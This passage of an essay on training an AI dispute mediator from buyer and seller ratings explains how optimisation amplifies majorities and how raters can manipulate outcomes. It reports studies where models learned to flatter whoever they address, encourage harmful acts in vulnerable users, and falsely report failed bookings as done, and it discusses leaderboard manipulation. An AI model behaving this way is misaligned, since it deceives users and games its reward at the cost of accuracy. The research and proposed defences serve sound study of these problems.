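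Both sides can approve of whatever they value in common. Both may prefer a proposal that states their arguments correctly, gets the delivery date right, gives reasons, follows the same procedure as in earlier disputes and pays on time. Even correct facts can lose both sides' approval if they affect the refund. Both parties can confirm when the parcel arrived if the date doesn't affect the outcome, but not if the seller's liability ended the day before. The developer can therefore use shared approval to train the mediator's explanations and procedure, and take the refund amount from documents or a judge.

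Shared approval carries more information when stakes are only partly opposed. A borrower and a lender will both dislike a payment date that falls just before payday, because the borrower is then more likely to miss it. The fair-minded buyer and seller from earlier sections, whose ideal refunds are $30 above the loss and $20 below it, both want the refund to rise with the loss. If each side's ratings fall with the square of the distance from its ideal, the highest-scoring refund is $45 after a $40 loss and $65 after a $60 loss. That refund is $5 too high each time, but it rises with the loss. Community Notes probably benefits from a similar overlap in interests, since few of its raters stand to gain or lose money from a note and many presumably care whether it is true.

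### Agreement that is empty or false

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximise its predicted score would settle on a bland style they call "optimally inoffensive". A mediator could learn to write that "the item did not meet expectations", which neither party will object to, instead of saying that the seller packed it badly. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach. That might make the writing more varied, but a mediator can avoid assigning fault in many styles. To prevent this, the developer would have to require each proposal to state a finding and an amount before anyone rates it.

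They also warn that a model may become good at writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are false. Requiring approval from both sides protects against claims that one side has a reason to dispute, but not when both sides share a mistake, when neither checks the sources, or when both gain from blaming an absent parcel carrier. If a mediator cites a repair quote that does not exist, and the resulting $40 refund suits both parties, both will approve. A developer can look for such errors by checking a random sample of jointly approved proposals against the original documents.

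### Refusing to approve

A party can also reject a proposal it would be willing to accept. Suppose the mediator earns a reward only when both parties approve, and the buyer's and seller's walk-away values are again $30 and $55. If both are honest, any refund between those values earns the reward. But if the seller approves only refunds of up to $35, the mediator learns to offer between $30 and $35. If the buyer also holds out for at least $50, no proposal earns a reward and the mediator learns nothing.

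If the dispute goes to the bank when the parties can't agree, any refund from $30 to $55 can be a stable outcome. For example, if the buyer will approve only $45 or more and the seller only $45 or less, neither can do better by changing that limit. The same is true of $31 and $54. Which refund the mediator learns depends on who can hold out longer, usually the merchant with thousands of sales. If the ratings are used only to train the mediator, holding out is easier still, because a refusal doesn't put the current settlement at risk.

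Truong and colleagues simulated organised refusal on Community Notes. When about 20% of all raters marked down every helpful note with a particular leaning, none of those notes appeared, while notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. If raters were polarised or chose what to rate by its leaning, a smaller group was enough, sometimes only 5%. X's code removes raters who match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time, but a large enough group changes the outcome, so its members pass this test. In a refund dispute, sellers are half the raters. The developer might still notice the refusals, because the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to around 1%.

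Penalising refusals creates a different problem, because raters may approve notes to protect their standing, and such approval is not evidence that the two sides agree. Since September 2022, Community Notes contributors have needed a record of agreeing with final outcomes before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that raters in the minority then moved toward the majority. Their average distance from zero on the viewpoint scale fell from 0.522 to 0.413. Among 1,202 users active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The company also changed owners that October, so the rule may not explain the whole shift.

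Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how consistent their ratings are, after allowing for their viewpoint and usual generosity, instead of by whether they agree with the outcome. In the Community Notes data, this method predicted ratings better than the existing one and did not penalise honest dissent. It would not expose a seller who rejects every refund above $35, because her ratings would be consistent.

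## What a model learns when it is optimised against contested ratings

Optimisation does not divide influence in proportion to labels, because a modest majority can end up deciding nearly every case. A seller who rejects every refund above $35 supplies only a fraction of the labels, and her influence on the model may not match that fraction.

### From a majority to near certainty

In the last step of training, the developer maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution is

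π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) is that answer's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. A small β means strong optimisation.

In the lending example, three lender labels for every borrower label gave 12% interest a reward ln 3 higher than 9%. If the starting model proposes both rates equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy is exp(ln 3/0.1) = 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely to propose 12% as 9%. Borrowers, who supplied a quarter of the labels, therefore get their preferred rate in about one loan in 59,000.

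*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general version of this result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the majority's answer when the starting model gives two answers equally often.

| Majority's share of labels | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
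|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | over 99.99% |
| 75% | 75% | 99.998% | over 99.99% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that, without any penalty, even a 51–49 split would produce the majority's answer every time. The starting model offers limited protection, because even if it proposed 12% on only one loan in a thousand, the policy trained with β = 0.1 would still propose it 98% of the time.

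A developer can get a similar effect without further training by generating several answers and using the highest-scoring one. If the original even-handed model generates ten answers per loan, a borrower gets 9% only when all ten propose it, which happens in one loan out of 1,024.

These figures describe an ideal optimum that real training doesn't reach. Slocum and colleagues note that amplification can also be useful when raters disagree because of random mistakes, since favouring the majority removes some of the noise. But training amplifies a majority made up of lenders just as much as one made up of neutral experts.

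### Telling each side what it wants to hear

Equal numbers of labels from the two sides prevent this kind of lead but give no protection when the model can detect who it is addressing.

Suppose the refund mediator writes separately to the buyer and the seller about who was at fault, and each recipient prefers the more flattering message three times in four. The combined labels split evenly between blaming the seller and blaming the buyer. But a reward model scores an answer in the context of a conversation, so it can learn to score blaming the seller ln 3 higher than blaming the buyer in conversations with buyers, and ln 3 lower in conversations with sellers. With β at 0.1, the mediator will then blame the party it isn't writing to 59,049 times as often as it blames the recipient.

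In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that a model can learn to target the users who reward harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise that 2% from their background and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. In another setting, users could not see that a booking tool had failed, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

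Language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad answers. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on such ratings, but not how often people give them. A mediator would have an easier task than the therapy chatbot because it only needs to tell buyers from sellers, and both have an obvious reason to reward a partisan answer.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept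 sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. OpenAI's early assessment does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data.

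When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the other party is not there to rate the answer. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) measured how often a model told both parties to a conflict that they were not at fault. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and paired each post with a version told by the other party.

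| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |

The large differences between the two columns suggest that the instructions and settings around a model matter as well as its training, but Klem and Peters could not identify which ones were responsible.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from preference labels. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The share of conflicts in which the model cleared both parties rose from 81.1% to 87.6% in OLMo 3 but fell from 71.0% to 47.0% in SmolLM3. Yang and colleagues conclude that most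 sycophancy arises earlier, in pre-training and in training on example conversations, but note that many of those examples came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training.

The mixed results make sense if preference training amplifies whatever the labels favour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used public reward models to score answers to questions in which the user had suggested something false. Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

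Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who label answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do. If so, results from models trained on independent raters' labels will understate how much a model learns to agree when the buyer and seller do the rating.

Sycophancy is especially harmful in a mediator. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic answers made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a relationship, while increasing their trust in the AI. A buyer who hears that the seller was entirely to blame may give the mediator the highest rating and then turn down a fair $40 offer.

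### Raters who learn what their ratings do

So far the ratings have stayed fixed while the model changed. In practice, developers retrain their models, and raters can watch the results.

A merchant who believes that her ratings have no effect has no reason to shade them. Suppose she rates a few hundred refunds harshly because she is annoyed, and after the next update the mediator offers her customers less. She now knows that her ratings have an effect, so her s in the shading formula moves away from zero. She rates more harshly still, and the next model trains on those ratings. Buyers who notice the change have a reason to shade their own ratings in response.

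Strong optimisation intensifies this contest while the two sides are nearly equal. With β at 0.1, moving the label share from 50% to 51% moves the policy by about ten percentage points, so each false label has about ten times the effect it would have at β = 1. Once one side is well ahead, strong optimisation weakens the contest. Borrowers who raised their share of the labels from 25% to 30% would still lose thousands of times for each time they won. They may reasonably stop rating, which increases the lenders' lead.

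Some evidence suggests that people adjust in this way. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, 2024), participants used a custom music player under different information and incentives about how their choices would affect later recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they already adapted their behaviour to recommendation systems in everyday life. Some ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too much of them later, even though they had less to gain from adapting than a merchant does.

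Raters on public leaderboards for language models can see their influence even more clearly. Users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site usually turns their votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. A higher rank can bring a developer publicity, funding and revenue, and one model can rise only if another falls. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100,000 past votes from LMArena to test how easily someone could manipulate such a ranking. Individual methods raised a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and a combination of methods raised one by up to 45.

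Fleisig and colleagues did not try this on a live leaderboard. They found that the amount of manipulation needed grows roughly in line with the number of votes, so a larger leaderboard is harder to manipulate but has no special immunity. They propose several defences:

- Operators can verify voters and look for people whose votes always help the same model.
- They can group similar prompts and give each group equal weight, so that nobody gains by flooding the site with one kind of question.
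- They can restrict the entry of many similar models.
- They can give less weight to wins by low-ranked models. In a test against one kind of manipulation, this cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

A marketplace could adopt the first two easily. Grouping would stop a merchant from gaining influence by rating hundreds of disputes about cracked screens, but she could still slant the ratings that count.

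### What the countermeasures cost

A developer can fit a separate reward model to each side's labels. The score gap is then no larger with nine lenders for every borrower than with one, and the developer can see which features both sides like and which they disagree about. But each model has fewer labels to learn from, and the developer still has to combine the models.

Adding the two models' scores favours whichever side labels more consistently. Suppose 99% of buyers' labels favour a $70 refund over a $40 one, while 75% of sellers' labels favour $40. The buyers' model gives $70 a lead of ln 99, or 4.60, and the sellers' model gives $40 a lead of 1.10, so their average favours $70 by 1.75. Pooling the same labels with equal weight would give $70 a 62% share and a lead of 0.49. Separate models can therefore give a side more to gain by exaggerating. To use the lower of the two scores instead,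 the developer has to choose a common zero, such as the average score of a coin toss, because Bradley–Terry training determines only the gaps between each model's scores.

Giving each side equal total weight is simpler, since it requires only one reward model. With 900 lender labels and 100 borrower labels, each borrower label counts nine times as much as a lender label, but so does any chance error in it. On a question that divides borrowers evenly, 100 labels will typically miss the true share by about five percentage points, which moves the combined share by 2.5 points. With β at 0.1, that can move the policy from 50% to 73%. A lender who poses as a borrower also gains nine times the influence.

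Neither method stops the mediator from flattering each side in turn. To prevent this, the developer can hide the rater's side from the policy. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) supports a related precaution, since all seven language models it tested judged cases differently when answering the user than when assessing the same cases independently. Their answers to users were more agreeable or noncommittal.

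The mediator's input must identify the buyer and the seller, but it need not show which of them will rate the answer. The developer can hide this by rewriting both accounts in the third person and sending both parties the same decision and explanation. Neither party then gets an explanation tailored to what they misunderstood, and the rewriting may drop a detail that matters. Hiding the rater's side also doesn't correct an imbalance in the labels. If sellers supply most of them, the mediator will still learn to give answers that sellers rate highly.

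Shapira and colleagues propose another remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic. To apply this penalty in a refund dispute, the developer would have to know which of the buyer's claims were false, which is usually what the mediator is supposed to find out.

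Weaker optimisation limits the damage from any remaining bias. With β at 1, a model trained on labels of which lenders supply three-quarters produces the rate they favour three-quarters of the time. But the model also learns less of what both sides agree on. If 90% of labels from both sides favour a polite message over a rude one, the model is rude about once in 3.5 billion messages with β at 0.1, but once in ten with β at 1. Slocum and colleagues partly avoid this trade-off with a method that sets the variety of answers separately from the pull toward the starting model. It worked best at a middle setting, because quality began to fall when they increased variety further.

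The developer can also stop training early, but cannot tell from the reward when to stop. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, its reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. To detect such a decline, a marketplace would need a set of real disputes, never used for training, that neutral reviewers have decided from the documents. If the mediator's scores rise while its agreement with the reviewers falls, it is learning to please the raters at the expense of accuracy.

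Such checks have to cover the kinds of people and disputes the model trained on. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect their manipulative models. Adding safety data to the training improved test scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. When they used another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

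At $20 per review, 400 neutral decisions would cost $8,000. If the mediator agrees with 80% of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the marketplace could detect a large decline but not a small one. A problem that affects 2% of users would appear in only about eight of the 400 cases. The developer can get more from the same reviews by giving the mediator each dispute twice, once in the buyer's words and once in the seller's. The refund should be the same both times, and any difference reveals favouritism even before a reviewer has decided the right amount.
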